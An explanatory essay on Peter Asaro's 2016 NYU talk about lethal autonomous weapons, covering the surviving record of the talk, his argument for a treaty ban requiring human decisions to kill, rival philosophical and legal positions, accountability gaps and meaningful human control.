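# Peter Asaro on lethal autonomous weapons at NYU's 2016 Ethics of AI conference

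## What was the talk, and what record of it survives?

On 14 October 2016 the philosopher Peter Asaro gave a talk at New York University called "Killer Robots and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons". An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that chooses and attacks a target without a person making that decision. Asaro had argued since at least 2009 that machines should not have this power, and wanted states to ban such weapons by treaty. The United Nations had been discussing the matter since 2013.

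### The conference and the speaker

The talk was part of "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a two-day conference hosted by NYU's Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness and the university's Center for Bioethics. Three NYU philosophers, Ned Block, David Chalmers and S. Matthew Liao, organised it. Their announcement, NYU's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), grouped the ethical questions by how soon they would arise. AI systems already in use raised questions about privacy and bias. Systems in the near future would raise questions about safety and moral responsibility, and the announcement's two examples were driverless cars and autonomous weapons. The question of whether a machine with human-level intelligence would have a moral status of its own was further off.

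On Friday morning, Nick Bostrom of Oxford spoke about the politics of developing artificial general intelligence, and Yann LeCun of Facebook and NYU gave a talk titled "Should We Fear Future AI Systems?" Saturday's talks were mostly about how to give advanced AI the right goals and whether people might one day have obligations to it.

NYU's programme lists Asaro's talk first in the Friday afternoon session on specific technologies, which Block chaired from 1:30 to 3:30. Kate Devlin spoke next on sex robots, followed by Vasant Dhar on the data that driverless cars collect and Adam Kolber on blockchain contracts. With four speakers in two hours, each would have had about half an hour, including questions.

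Asaro teaches media studies at The New School, a university a few streets from NYU, and has a background in engineering as well as philosophy. The biography that the University of Ottawa published lists a doctorate in the history, philosophy and sociology of science and a master's degree in computer science. According to The New School's *Peter Asaro*, a faculty profile, he also worked on robot vision and helped design the language interface of Wolfram|Alpha, a question-answering engine. (Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes it, spoke in the next session that afternoon.)

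In September 2009 Asaro founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. The four called for international discussion of a ban, and wrote in their mission statement that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". In 2012 the committee joined other non-governmental organisations to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that seeks the treaty. *Why killer robots 'must be stopped'*, a press extract from Stanford CIS, the law centre where Asaro was an affiliate scholar, gives the coalition's size as 59 groups, including Human Rights Watch. Asaro became one of the campaign's spokespeople, so he was part of the effort he proposed to describe to the NYU audience.

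### The questions in the abstract

Asaro's one-paragraph abstract begins with the question he called central: is it ethical to delegate the decision to use lethal force to a system that is not under meaningful human control? Meaningful human control requires a person to understand and judge each attack and be able to stop it, not merely to be present. Asaro posed this as an open question, though he had plainly answered no in print four years earlier.

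Asaro next asked who, "or what", could or should be held responsible when such a system uses lethal force improperly. Who could be held responsible and who should be are different questions. A court may find nobody it can legally convict, or it may find an operator whom it would be unfair to blame because no operator could have foreseen what the machine did. Writers on the subject call either result an accountability gap.

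Asaro then promised to discuss the campaign's work for a treaty and the debate within the United Nations. As Sauer wrote in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), published the same month, states had only held three informal expert meetings under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. Asaro also wanted to talk about the role of engineers and scientists in these discussions. In 2015, more than 3,000 AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter warning of a military AI arms race.

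At the end of the abstract, Asaro asked what a treaty, or the failure to get one, would imply for limits on machines that make lethal decisions outside war. The question follows from his earlier case for a ban. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) rested the ban partly on human rights law, which also applies in peacetime, and listed policing, crowd control, borders, prisons and the guarding of buildings as other areas where the same principle would hold. He returned to the police in a 2016 paper on automating their use of force.

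In July 2016, shortly before the conference, police in Dallas killed a gunman with explosives mounted on a robot. People steered the robot and set off the charge, so it was not an autonomous weapon. Stanford CIS lists an article on police use of robots to kill among Asaro's press coverage.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The claims in the abstract all depend on which weapons Asaro means. In an interview more than three years after the talk, Carnegie Council's *Killer Robots, Ethics, & Governance, with Peter Asaro* (2020), he described software, connected to radar, cameras or other sensors, that distinguishes targets from non-targets and then applies force. He began by contrasting these more mundane systems with the Terminator, because the public picture of such weapons comes from films.

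Asaro's 2012 article defines an autonomous weapon system more exactly, as any system that can target and initiate potentially lethal force with no person directly supervising it or directly taking part in the decision to kill. The definition concerns only how the decision to use force is made. It sets no minimum level of intelligence and doesn't mention the machine's appearance or the size of the explosion it makes. Asaro pointed out that this focus on the decision was new in arms control, since earlier treaties had dealt with particular weapons and their effects.

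The American Predator and Reaper drones, which many people would have had in mind in 2016, could take off and land by themselves, fly from one satellite-navigation point to the next, and hold an orbit over a chosen spot. They carried laser-guided missiles and satellite-guided bombs, which steer themselves after launch. But they fall outside Asaro's definition, which doesn't depend on how much of the flying is automated, because a crew on the ground chose the target and decided to fire. Asaro told a reporter, in an interview excerpted by Stanford CIS, that remote-control tanks would probably fall outside the proposed ban for the same reason.

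An unarmed surveillance drone might send pictures to a computer in another country, which picks out a vehicle and orders a guided missile to launch from a third place, with nobody reviewing the choice or the launch. The three machines form an autonomous weapon only when a communications link joins them, which is why Asaro preferred to write of an autonomous weapon *system*. This also makes arms inspection difficult, because an inspector could examine all three machines without learning whether a person reviews the computer's choice before the missile launches.

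Asaro conceded that mines, booby traps, certain guided missiles and some automatic defence systems are precursors to lethal autonomous weapons, in that they too can kill without a specific human decision at the moment of the attack.

The 2012 wording is also inconsistent about what makes a weapon autonomous. Under the main definition, a system must both target and start the use of force without a person. A few pages later, Asaro described the six steps of the US Air Force's "kill chain" (find, fix, track, target, engage and assess) and wrote that a system counts as autonomous if it automates "either the target or the engage steps". A machine that draws up a list of people to attack but leaves a soldier to press the button for each would be an autonomous weapon under the later wording but not under the main definition. The targeting decision (the choice of whom or what to attack) is separate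 from the choice to fire, and a treaty would have to settle whether a machine may take over just one of them.

### Two duties in the law of war

Much of the early argument about these weapons was legal. Asaro said the main question under existing law was whether an autonomous system could satisfy two duties in international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict and includes the Geneva Conventions.

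Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only combatants. Classifying a soldier in uniform is nearly a simple sorting task, but civilians who join in the fighting are harder to classify because they lose their protection while they do so. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for when this happens. The act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, it must cause that harm directly, in one step, and the person must have designed it to help one side in the conflict against the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers to support an insurgent group meets all three. If the same villager fires the same rifle to stop soldiers from unlawfully killing a neighbour, the third condition fails and the villager remains a protected civilian, even though the two scenes might look identical from the air.

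Proportionality is the duty not to attack even a lawful target when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive for the military gain. An army may attack an ammunition truck, but if it is parked beside a crowded hospital, the commander has to weigh the military value of destroying it against the people likely to die. Some civilian deaths can be lawful under this rule, and there is no fixed ratio of deaths to military gain. In *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee*, Asaro (2025) told UN delegates that this weighing includes the value of a target to an operation and of the operation to a wider strategy, the value of a piece of infrastructure to a family or a country, and the value of the lives at risk.

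### The surviving evidence

The best evidence of what Asaro told the NYU audience is the recording. NYU streamed the conference live and links to the videos from the conference page. Each session has its own video, and Asaro's talk opens the one on specific technologies. Nobody seems to have published a transcript or captions for it. Some of the other talks are better documented. Stephen Wolfram posted a full text of his, *A Short Talk on AI Ethics*, three days after speaking, and the page for Yudkowsky's *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (2016) has slides and the minute at which to start the video.

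The longest text on Asaro's talk is the abstract in the conference programme. It is good evidence of what he meant to cover but weaker evidence of what he said, because he wrote it as a plan ("I will also explore") and had only half an hour for ethics, responsibility, a treaty campaign, the United Nations, the police and the duties of engineers.

33rd Square's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog post from that December, embeds the session videos with a paragraph under each speaker's name. The paragraph on Asaro is not an independent summary, because it is the abstract with "I will also explore" changed to "Asaro also explores". The post helps confirm that a recording of the session exists, but it has no other value as evidence about the talk.

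Stanford CIS's *Killer Machines and Sex Robots* preserves a passage from one outlet's report on the session. The reporter found Asaro's tone "chilling" and quoted him as telling the audience that "targeting a weapon is an act — a moral act". Pulling the trigger, he said, is another moral act, and these are "the two crucial acts that we should not have become fully autonomous". This is the most useful quotation from the talk because it shows Asaro objecting to the automation of targeting and of firing alike, which is closer to the "either" wording of 2012 than to the main definition. John Horgan, who attended the conference, quoted nothing from the talk in his Scientific American article *How Would AI Cover an AI Conference?* He mentioned it mainly to complain that killer robots distract from the civilians whom existing weapons kill.

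The other outlet is the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. On 21 November 2016 it published *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?* (Davey, 2016). The institute was funding Asaro's research at the time and ran the article in a series about its grants, so this is a sympathetic profile of a grantee. It quotes Asaro extensively, but Davey identifies only two of the quotations as coming from the conference.

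One of the two quotations is garbled. As printed, Asaro warned of a threat to international law, whose standards serve "to hold people accountable for hold states accountable", and the rest of the sentence is no clearer. Stanford CIS (2016) reprinted it with changes in square brackets that make it about people who blame a system for malfunctioning instead of taking responsibility for their own decisions. That is probably what Asaro meant, but the bracketed words are an editor's guess. The second quotation is clear. Asaro explained that as the systems grow more sophisticated they become less predictable, and so "psychologically commanders feel less responsible for what those systems do".

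Asaro's other remarks in the article may not come from the talk. They include a comparison with driverless cars, a remark that the victim of a wrongful attack has no real legal recourse, and a call to prohibit automated decisions over violent force. Davey introduced them in the present tense ("Asaro explains", "says Asaro") but used the past tense for the two conference quotations, which suggests a separate interview. Asaro had also discussed the work on the institute's podcast.

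The quotations from the day therefore concern the first two questions in the abstract, delegation and responsibility. The only written evidence that Asaro discussed the treaty, the United Nations, the engineers and the police at NYU is the abstract's statement that he would.

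## Why did Asaro say a machine should not decide to kill?

In the part of his talk that Stanford CIS preserves, Asaro said that targeting a weapon and pulling the trigger are separate moral acts, and that neither should become fully autonomous. A person or a machine could do each act, so there are four combinations.

| Who selects the target | Who fires | Example | What the claim implies |
|---|---|---|---|
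| Person | Person | A drone crew picks out a vehicle and launches a missile at it | No objection of this kind |
| Person | Machine | An officer names a vehicle, and the weapon decides whether and when to strike it | Wrong, because a machine decides to fire |
| Machine | Person | A computer lists targets, and a soldier presses a button for each | Wrong, unless the soldier really judges each target |
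| Machine | Machine | A sentry gun detects people and shoots them | Wrong on both counts |

Suppose an officer picks out an enemy commander's car in the morning, and the weapon finds and destroys it in the afternoon, when the commander's children are in the back seat. A person chose the target, but nobody judged whether to attack it with the children there. Asaro's claim rules this out. It is therefore stricter than the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which classes a weapon as only "semi-autonomous" if it attacks only targets an operator has selected (quoted in Anderson and Waxman, 2017, *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*). An ordinary guided missile is different because a person decides to fire it and the missile only steers.

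When a machine selects targets and a person fires, whether the weapon is fully autonomous depends on how much the person decides. In his 2012 article, Asaro wrote that a poorly trained person at a screen, verifying a stream of targets and pressing a button for each, "may be no better than an automaton". A soldier who approves every target within two seconds is shooting at people whom a machine chose. To make a real decision, the person needs training, information and enough time to deliberate, and must answer for the result. Someone who meets these conditions can recheck the evidence and reject the computer's choice, which makes that choice only a suggestion.

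In what the military calls a "human-on-the-loop" system, the machine goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. Asaro thought this veto changed little and only made the system look like a middle position, because his test was whether the machine selects targets or fires without direct human control.

### The argument of the 2012 article

The quotation from NYU gives Asaro's view without his reasons, which are in the 2012 article. He didn't number his premises, but the argument runs roughly like this:

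1. Everyone has a right to life, and killing a person is permissible only under limited conditions.
2. Deciding whether those conditions hold in a particular case takes human judgement.
3. A machine is not a moral or legal agent, so it cannot make that judgement or answer for it.
4. Someone who has the authority to kill may pass it only to another responsible agent.
5. Therefore nobody may pass the authority to kill to a machine, and a person must decide on each use of lethal force.

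Asaro's first premise was the right to life, which under human rights law belongs to all people at all times, whatever their nationality, so a war doesn't suspend it. He added that a legitimate killing cannot be arbitrary, by which he seems to have meant that somebody must have considered the particular case. A machine that applied one rule to everybody would be consistent, but nobody would have asked whether the rule suited the person the machine was about to kill.

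Asaro relied mostly on the law of war for the second premise. He pointed out that the Red Cross's three conditions for attacking a civilian who joins the fighting are guidelines that someone has to interpret. He contrasted this with chess, where a computer can beat a grandmaster because the rules are well defined and need no interpretation. Proportionality is even harder, because the lives at risk and the military objective have no fixed values, and Asaro thought that commanders partly set these values as they weigh them. On his reading, the law imposes a duty to deliberate about the human cost of an attack, and a program would not fulfill that duty by calculating the same answer.

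Asaro supported his second and third premises with due process, which he described as the right to question the rules and how officials apply them, and to appeal to human understanding. He argued that a state would destroy this right if it replaced its judges and juries with a program, however well the program performed. His fourth premise comes from the chain of command. When a general hands a decision to a captain, the captain becomes responsible for it and the general keeps a duty to supervise, but a machine cannot take on responsibility in this way.

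The analogy with a court is limited. A soldier shot by a human sniper from a kilometre away gets no hearing either, so due process can't by itself show that an enemy has a right to a human attacker. The appeal to the law of war has a similar weakness. Asaro was right that the law was written with human combatants in mind, but there were no others at the time, so it doesn't follow that it was meant to exclude machines. He wanted a treaty partly to make the requirement for a human decision explicit.

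Asaro separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make decisions to kill acceptably from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. None of the five steps in his argument depends on machines being inaccurate. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross later made the same distinction, between objections based on the limits of technology and ethical objections that hold whatever the technology can do. Asaro raised both kinds. He doubted that machines would match human performance for some time, but he also wrote that a person should review any automated decision to kill even if the machine were measurably better than people. Better computer vision would therefore answer his first objection but not his second.

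Asaro argued that a ban would have four benefits. It would set a principled limit before armies gradually automated everything, and it would direct research money towards systems that help people act lawfully. It would also limit the damage the new weapons might do to the existing norms of war, and it would establish in law that an automated process cannot give a human life the consideration it is due. Only someone who already accepts the moral argument will count the fourth as a benefit, but a government that rejects that argument could still want the other three.

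### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might be able to follow the law of war. As Asaro's article describes it, Arkin proposes translating that law and a mission's rules of engagement into constraints on a robot's program. An "ethical governor" would check each action and block any that the law prohibits. A robot can also be sacrificed, so it needn't shoot first when it is unsure who is approaching, and it doesn't feel fear or want revenge. Anderson and Waxman note that Arkin treats this as a hypothesis, which engineers should test by trying to build such machines.

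This is an objection to premise 2, that the judgement has to be human. If robots would break the law less often than soldiers do, requiring human judgement would lead to more deaths, which would be hard to justify to the victims' families.

Asaro's best answer is that an army could use the same technology without giving it the final decision. If a program can distinguish civilians from combatants better than a soldier can, the army can use it to advise soldiers. Remote control already keeps soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear that leads to mistakes.

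In fast combat, though, the advice is only useful if someone has time to take it, and Anderson and Waxman expect speed to be a main reason for automating weapons. A soldier can also overrule good advice and kill the wrong person. Asaro has to accept that his rule might sometimes lead to more deaths.

Robert Sparrow, who co-founded the robot arms control committee with Asaro, argues instead that the average soldier's record is the wrong standard. We can expect soldiers to spare civilians every time because they are able to, even though many fail. An army that negligently killed two civilians couldn't excuse itself by saying that other armies would have killed three. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks civilians have a right not to be attacked, but it won't persuade someone who cares only about the number of deaths.

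Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, opposed a ban in a 2012 policy paper, and Asaro spent much of his article answering it. They assumed that autonomous weapons were inevitable and would arrive in small steps, which would make a ban unworkable. This is an objection to his move from the moral conclusion to a treaty, not to any of his premises. Asaro replied that people call inventions inevitable only in hindsight. Electric cars had existed for a century without replacing petrol ones. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions hadn't eliminated either weapon, but they had made both harder to sell at a profit and to use without repercussions. He thought the small steps were a reason to draw a line early, since a series of tolerable changes can have an intolerable result.

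In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman wrote that the moral argument rests on a principle "one either accepts or does not accept", an objection they had already made in 2012. Asaro had answered then that the principle doesn't stand alone, because the law of war and due process already contain it. Anderson and Waxman think instead that the law doesn't make a weapon illegal merely for being autonomous, and that a ban would be new law. They also see human judgement as a means of protecting people in war. They argue that if machines clearly killed fewer people and did less damage, that would at some point have to outweigh the value of having a human decide. This is the real disagreement over premise 2, and experiments with robots wouldn't settle it.

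Another of their objections is harder for Asaro to answer. Before launching an autonomous weapon, a commander still has to judge whether civilians are likely to be nearby and what the attack would gain. The commander might send it to fight enemy aircraft over the open ocean, or set it not to fire if it detects any civilian. On this view, a person has already made the judgement before the launch, so it is too much to require that someone decide on each use of force.

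Asaro allowed that a treaty might exempt some borderline cases, such as defences against ballistic missiles. For weapons that search for people, he could argue that someone who judges an area to be a legitimate target hasn't judged the person who walks into it three hours later. But an artillery officer who shells a trench doesn't consider each person in it either. The 2012 article requires a considered human decision "in each and every use of force", but doesn't specify how many deaths or hours a single use can include.

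### Dignity and the 2020 chapter

Asaro returned to the subject in "Autonomous Weapons and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 book edited by the conference organiser, S. Matthew Liao. According to Massaguer Gómez's Spanish review of the book, *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Asaro first discussed practical problems, including attacks on civilians, unpredictable behaviour and hacking. He then argued that a machine cannot understand the value of life, so it violates a person's dignity when it decides to kill them. This objection would remain even if engineers solved all the practical problems.

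The chapter may have grown out of the talk, but nobody seems to have called it the published version. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that much of the book derived from the 2016 conference, and according to a library catalogue note, the book "emerged in part" from the NYU event. Neither links Asaro's chapter in particular to the talk, and The New School's short announcement, *SMS Faculty Member Peter Asaro Publishes a Chapter*, doesn't mention the talk.

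The chapter gives dignity more weight than Asaro did in 2012. He named it in his conclusion then, alongside morality, justice and law, but his argument depended on whether a machine could hold authority and responsibility. By 2020, according to Massaguer Gómez, Asaro's main objection was that the machine doesn't understand what it is destroying. That objection is more intuitive and probably easier to attack.

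The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), she grants that these weapons violate human dignity but finds that the word has too many meanings to be the basis for a ban. In a hospital, dignity can be about help with using the toilet, while in a war zone it has more to do with death and suffering. Some writers think it belongs only to individuals, and others extend it to the whole species. Other weapons can threaten dignity too. Sharkey cites Dieter Birnbacher, who argued that the dread civilians feel under autonomous weapons can violate their dignity, but that remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread.

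Sharkey's doubts about dignity apply more to the 2020 objection than to any of the numbered premises, and Asaro could drop the word "dignity" from the 2012 article without losing any step of his argument. Defenders of dignity can also be more precise. Sharkey describes a report for Germany's Böll Foundation that separates the attacker's duty to make a considered decision from the victim's right to appeal to an enemy's humanity. The duty is close to Asaro's premise 2, but the right is more doubtful in modern war, because someone under a bomber can't appeal to the crew.

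Sharkey prefers to argue from what machines can't do. A person might realise that a group of insurgents has stopped to bury its dead, or that adults have forced a child to carry a rifle, and she sees no good reason to expect machines to develop that kind of understanding. This argument is easier to explain to a sceptical engineer, but it depends on the limits of technology, so each improvement in the machines weakens it. Asaro built his moral argument to avoid that problem.

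*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* quotes Asaro's 2012 conclusion as a clear statement of the view it opposes. Under the paper's test, a weapon shows respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. This leaves open whether any weapon could pass, but it makes the machine's lack of understanding irrelevant, so anyone who accepts the test has to reject Asaro's 2020 objection outright.

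### Must a person make the final judgement?

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh disagrees, and names Asaro as one of the people he is answering in *Fire and Forget* (MacIntosh, 2021). He responds to a 2016 chapter in which Asaro argued that the public expects people to control weapons and that the law should require this. Asaro appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision of the law of war that invokes "the dictates of public conscience". MacIntosh complains that nobody has defended this position in depth, but he doesn't cite the 2012 article in which Asaro tried to.

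MacIntosh asks readers to choose between a bad person who would kill someone who doesn't deserve it and a good robot that would not. Most would pick the robot, so he concludes that we should want "meaningful moral control", meaning that the right thing happens, whoever or whatever brings it about. This denies premise 2 and makes premise 3 unimportant, because a machine needn't be an agent to produce the right result.

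He then lists cases in which requiring a person to make the final decision would do harm. A commander may think most clearly before the battle and expect to be confused or tempted later. A radio link for recalling a weapon might also let an enemy take control of it. A person who has to carry out a justified killing may suffer lasting psychological damage, which a machine would not. And an operator may be too slow to approve each shot when an aircraft carrier needs to shoot down anything large and fast that approaches without identifying itself as civilian.

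On dignity, he imagines a village that Islamic State is about to overrun, with only an automatic sentry gun to defend it. He says the villagers should surely switch it on. A captive might also prefer a quick death from a machine to a slow beheading by a person who could show mercy and refuses. He argues that even if death by robot is bad in itself, it can be the lesser evil, just as someone escaping a fire may have to grab a hot door handle.

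The choice between a bad person and a good robot leaves out the option Asaro recommended, a responsible person advised by a good machine. It also assumes that the robot is good, which someone has to establish before sending it out. Many of MacIntosh's other cases are meant to do without human judgement but include it. The villagers know who is coming and decide to fight them, and the commander has weighed the attack before launching it. These examples mostly support relying on a judgement made in advance, a position Anderson and Waxman also support. The carrier resembles the missile defences that Asaro was willing to discuss exempting. But the sentry gun does show that an absolute rule would be hard to defend, since it would mean telling the villagers that they must die because nobody is free to approve each shot.

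Sparrow also wants a ban, but he concedes more than Asaro does. He thinks machines might reliably recognise military targets in restricted settings, such as submarine warfare or attacks on tanks in a defined area, though they would still struggle to tell when an enemy had surrendered or was too badly wounded to fight. He also doubts that launching an autonomous weapon always hands a decision to it. Perhaps the weapon is just the tool with which an officer kills. Officers already use weapons without knowing whom they will kill, such as mines and cruise missiles fired at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away.

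If Sparrow is right, premise 4 may be true and still not apply, because the officer has kept the authority. Asaro's best reply is that the officer who fires the cruise missile at least chose the place it would hit. Mines are a harder comparison, but they don't help the other side much, since Asaro had already called them precursors of autonomous weapons and pointed to the treaty against them. Sparrow adds that the more a weapon's supporters praise its ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to see it as a mere tool. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, in a chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, also finds that some of the usual arguments fail to separate these weapons morally from older ones. He thinks the problem with autonomous weapons at present is that they are unpredictable.

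Sparrow himself argues for a ban on the grounds that sending a robot to kill someone shows contempt for that person. Mutilating a corpse is a war crime for the same reason, even though the dead person doesn't suffer. What counts as contempt depends partly on what people believe, and Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill. He admits that this makes his case weaker than many critics would like, but he thinks it is enough to justify a treaty.

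Public attitudes can change. Anderson and Waxman suggest that people who come to trust driverless cars may expect the same technology in weapons. Asaro resisted that comparison when he spoke to Davey, arguing that anyone who uses a weapon intends to do harm. But if the public did get used to autonomous weapons, Sparrow would lose much of his case, while none of the premises in Asaro's 2012 argument depends on public attitudes.

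## Who answers for a wrongful killing, and what counts as human control?

The two remarks on responsibility that Davey quoted from the NYU talk raise separate problems. If states and commanders blame a malfunction for their own decisions, the law mostly determines whether that excuse works. Asaro also told the audience that commanders "don't internalize responsibility in the same way" when systems are less predictable, which is a psychological claim that experiments can test.

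### Five candidates for blame

Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" describes a pilotless aircraft, run by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and plainly want to surrender. The aircraft hasn't misread the scene, and nobody ordered the bombing. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot. Sparrow argued that a war can be just only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine, found that blaming any of them would be unfair or pointless, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

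Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. The robot itself is the easiest candidate for responsibility to rule out, because a crime requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a robot has no intentions of the relevant kind. International courts also generally try only human beings, and a robot couldn't suffer a punishment or learn from it.

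The commander is the next obvious person to blame. An officer who sent the aircraft out hoping it would kill surrendering soldiers would be guilty, as with any other weapon, but the officer in this case only meant it to attack enemy troops. The doctrine of command responsibility also makes superiors criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to applying this doctrine here. First, the aircraft has no guilty mind, so strictly there is no subordinate's crime. Second, the commander may have had no warning. Third, nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it. Fourth, if the radio link is down, the commander may lack the effective control it requires.

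The lack of warning might matter less over time. Human Rights Watch leaves open whether knowing about one robot's unlawful attack would put commanders on notice about every robot of that model. If a court ruled that it did, the second commander whose aircraft bombed surrendering soldiers would have a much weaker excuse than the first.

The programmer probably wrote part of the software years earlier, along with many colleagues, and did not intend or foresee the bombing. Even if somebody had intended it, the programmer and the operator could blame each other, and a prosecutor would have to work out whose instructions led to the deaths.

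That leaves the manufacturer and the state. The soldiers' families might try to sue the manufacturer, but in the United States a contractor that built a weapon to the government's design is immune unless it deliberately misled the military. Even without that immunity, the families would have to prove a defect in very complex software, and the deaths alone wouldn't prove one. The American military is also immune from suits over wartime combat.

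International law makes it much easier to assign responsibility to the state, as Human Rights Watch concedes. States also sometimes pay voluntarily. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, gives the example of Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, who left his base in Afghanistan without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage. The United States compensated the victims' families even though Bales had acted outside the chain of command. The accountability gap is therefore narrower than its name suggests, because a state can answer for the dead soldiers even if there is no person whom a court could convict.

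### Driverless cars and strict liability

Asaro contrasted this with driverless cars. If a car runs someone over, the victim can sue the company that made it. Davey reported that Volvo, among others, intended to accept strict liability, which means paying for accidental harm whether or not the company was at fault. That liability gives carmakers a reason to make their cars safer. Armies can sue their suppliers over bad products, but the people those armies wrongly attack can't. Asaro said weapons makers therefore have no similar reason to improve their products unless the armies that buy them insist, in *Autonomous Weapons*, an interview the Future of Life Institute published in November 2016.

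This is just as true of an ordinary artillery shell, whose victims can't sue the maker either. But a court can at least ask what the gunner and the officer knew when they fired the shell. With an autonomous weapon, criminal law may also fail to hold anyone responsible, and there is no civil law to fall back on.

One proposal is to apply strict liability in war, treating whoever deploys a weapon as fully responsible for what it does. Asaro doubted that this would work, because in practice we don't hold people responsible for events they couldn't anticipate. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault wouldn't deter anyone or give victims justice. Human Rights Watch is right that a payment doesn't condemn anybody. But Asaro's account of the carmakers assumes that the prospect of paying makes companies careful, and it might make a defence ministry somewhat more careful too.

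Leveringhaus doubts that there is much of a responsibility gap. People who deploy an autonomous weapon know that it may behave unexpectedly, and they choose to impose that risk on everyone nearby. It would be strange to excuse them because they couldn't predict which person it would wrongly kill. He also questions Sparrow's starting point. On one view of the ethics of war, a killing is permissible if the target was liable to attack, whether or not anyone can answer for it. That view wouldn't excuse bombing soldiers who had surrendered, but it implies that a responsibility gap alone can't make every use of these weapons wrong.

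The argument from risk seems morally right, but the law is less helpful. Heather Roff, a researcher at Arizona State University whom the institute interviewed together with Asaro, pointed out that the law of armed conflict has no general doctrine of negligence, and that sometimes even recklessness is not enough to hold anyone responsible. States could change that by making it a crime to deploy an unpredictable weapon recklessly. This would be a smaller step than a ban, so the accountability gap is a weaker reason for a ban than Asaro's argument that nobody may delegate the decision to kill. Leveringhaus still ends up close to Asaro in practice, because he thinks deploying these weapons would be reckless in most of the places where states have fought in the past 25 years. An autonomous submarine, for example, might mistake a boat full of refugees for an enemy vessel.

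### Do people feel less responsible?

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested a claim close to Asaro's second one. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each emergency the screen showed six possible actions, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the group. Participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. In the last emergency every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

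People who had only one available action felt less morally responsible for the crash than people who had two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from each other. The people with one action also made better decisions in the earlier rounds, because the AI had removed all the wrong actions. A designer who wants fewer crashes would therefore choose the one-action interface, even though its operators feel the least responsible.

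This supports Asaro only in part, because Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had, whereas Asaro's claim was about how predictable the system is. The participants were also online volunteers using a simulated parcel drone, and a commander with years of training might feel differently. The result applies more directly to soldiers who approve a machine's targets. All the participants could reject every action offered, but they did so in only 44 of about 2,800 decisions. People who can only approve an action or do nothing seem to feel that they have no choice, even though they can refuse.

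*Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes surveys in the United States, Japan and Germany in which people readily blamed the robot and partly excused humans higher in the chain of command who had worked with an autonomous system instead of another person. An officer who blames a malfunction might therefore find a sympathetic public, as Asaro feared.

### Meaningful human control

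Asaro's remedy was to keep a person properly in charge. This is usually called "meaningful human control", a phrase coined by the campaign group Article 36. He told the Future of Life Institute that each of the three words matters. *Control* means somebody can call the weapon off. *Meaningful*, which he considered the crucial word, means the person has to think through what the attack will do and take responsibility for it, which requires knowing where the weapon is and what is happening around it. If the system proposes a target, the person must be able to check it against something other than the system's own proposal. Asaro didn't define *human* separately, but he said people belong in these decisions because they can consider whether an act is legally and morally justified.

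Asaro's example of failed human control is someone who sits in a room and authorises firing every time a light comes on, much like the button-presser in his 2012 article. The operator could prevent the shot by not pressing the button, but knows nothing about the target, so the control isn't meaningful, even with a second button marked "reject".

Asaro also thought it clearly a problem if a weapon could range over many miles for many days and select its own targets. Its commander may have been well informed at launch and may even be able to recall it. But Roff explained that a commander has to judge proportionality in each attack, and a weapon that goes from one attack to the next without checking back has in practice taken over that judgement.

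Roff added that an attack needn't mean every single bullet, and that states would have to decide how much an attack covers, with limits on time and area. This partly answers a question that Asaro's 2012 article left open. A weapon that destroys six tanks in one field within ten minutes might be carrying out a single attack that its commander has judged, while a three-day patrol over a province could hardly count as one. But governments that want such weapons have a reason to define an attack broadly.

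Roff, in work with Article 36, had described human control as three nested layers. Before a war, a state trains its soldiers, reviews new weapons for legality and sets up lines of command. During the fighting, commanders apply the law of war and the rules of engagement to particular attacks. Afterwards, tribunals such as the one at Nuremberg or the International Criminal Court can try those responsible for crimes. Autonomous weapons cause problems mainly during the fighting. If a commander judges none of the attacks, good training and careful testing can't make up for that, and a tribunal will struggle to find anyone who decided on them.

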